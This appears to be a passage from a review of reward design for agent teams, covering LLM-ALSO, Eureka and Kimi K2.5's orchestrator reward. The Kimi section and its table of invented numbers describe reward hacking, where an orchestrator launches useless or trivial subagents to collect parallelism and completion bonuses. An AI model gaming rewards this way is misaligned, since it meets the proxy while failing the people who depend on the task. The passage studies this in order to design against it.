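The comparison is biased towards LLM-ALSO in two ways. Its reported runs in the smaller tasks lasted 2.05 million steps, but the diagnosis, pilots and branches took roughly another 10 million. Teams trained with only the food reward had no extra training. The reported run also joins the winning pieces, which may have won partly by luck, whereas the single-model baseline trained its chosen reward from scratch. Training new teams with the final sequence of rewards, without selecting among copies, would show how much of the gain came from the rewards.

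In another test on the 10×10 grid, one model filled both roles while the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The average was 0.26, hardly better than the 0.25 for a fixed reward chosen by one model, so changing the reward during training was not enough by itself in that task.

### Whether hand-made rewards are ending

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that hand-made numerical rewards for teams of agents are becoming obsolete. A designer would instead describe the goal in ordinary language, and a language model would write and revise the reward. Their strongest evidence is Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated robotics tasks. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

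However, Su and colleagues acknowledge that such systems mainly address single agents and that direct demonstrations with teams are limited. They propose a future experiment comparing language models with human experts on team rewards. They also concede that an instruction to cooperate can mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping.

In the team experiments so far, language models have found useful rewards, but people still supplied the six potentials in LLM-ALSO and the measurements in Urgun and Gungor's kitchens. Models may need less of this help as they improve, since in one kitchen the model did almost as well without the measurements. Even then, a reward written by a model can favor holding the ball over shooting, just as a hand-made one can.

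### Kimi's reward for using subagents

Developers of language-model teams still add proxy rewards by hand. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can act as an *orchestrator*, a model that divides a task among up to 100 subagents working in parallel. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls it the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, only the orchestrator learns, while the subagents stay fixed. Developers therefore don't have to decide which subagent deserves credit for a correct answer.

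According to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, the orchestrator tended to do all the work itself, a failure the developers call *serial collapse*. They therefore trained it on

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ rewards the quality of the final answer, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards starting subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. The second term is necessary because an orchestrator can start many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. The developers call this *spurious parallelism*.

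The table illustrates the incentives with invented numbers. Each subagent earns a bonus of 0.01, and completing all the subtasks earns 0.20.

| Plan | Chance of a correct answer | With parallel bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Five useful subtasks, all completed | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Twenty useless subtasks, none completed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
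| Twenty trivial subtasks, all completed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With the parallel bonus alone, starting twenty useless subagents earns the most. The completion bonus makes five useful subtasks better than twenty unfinished ones, but the orchestrator could still earn more by assigning trivial subtasks. Once both bonuses are gone, the useful plan earns the most, so the developers reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, this encourages parallel work early and gradually shifts the focus to success at the task.

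The developers also limit the time a task may take, measured in *critical steps*. At each stage, they count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_t\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

Suppose a task needs four searches of ten steps each. One agent takes 40 steps, but an orchestrator that spends one step starting four parallel subagents needs only 11. If it divides the same work unevenly, so that one subagent has 31 steps and the others have three each, it needs 32. Adding trivial subagents does not help the orchestrator stay within the limit, because it does not shorten the longest branch. The limit therefore still favors dividing work well after the bonuses have disappeared.

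During training, accuracy and the number of parallel subagents rose together. The published description of the reward gives no starting weights, no schedule for reducing them and no comparison with training without the added terms, so how much each part contributed is unknown.

*SwarmBench* (2026) tests models as orchestrators, measuring how many subagents run at once and how much time they save. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The bonus for starting subagents may have continued to affect Kimi K2.5's behavior after the bonus ended, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the benchmark to identify the cause.
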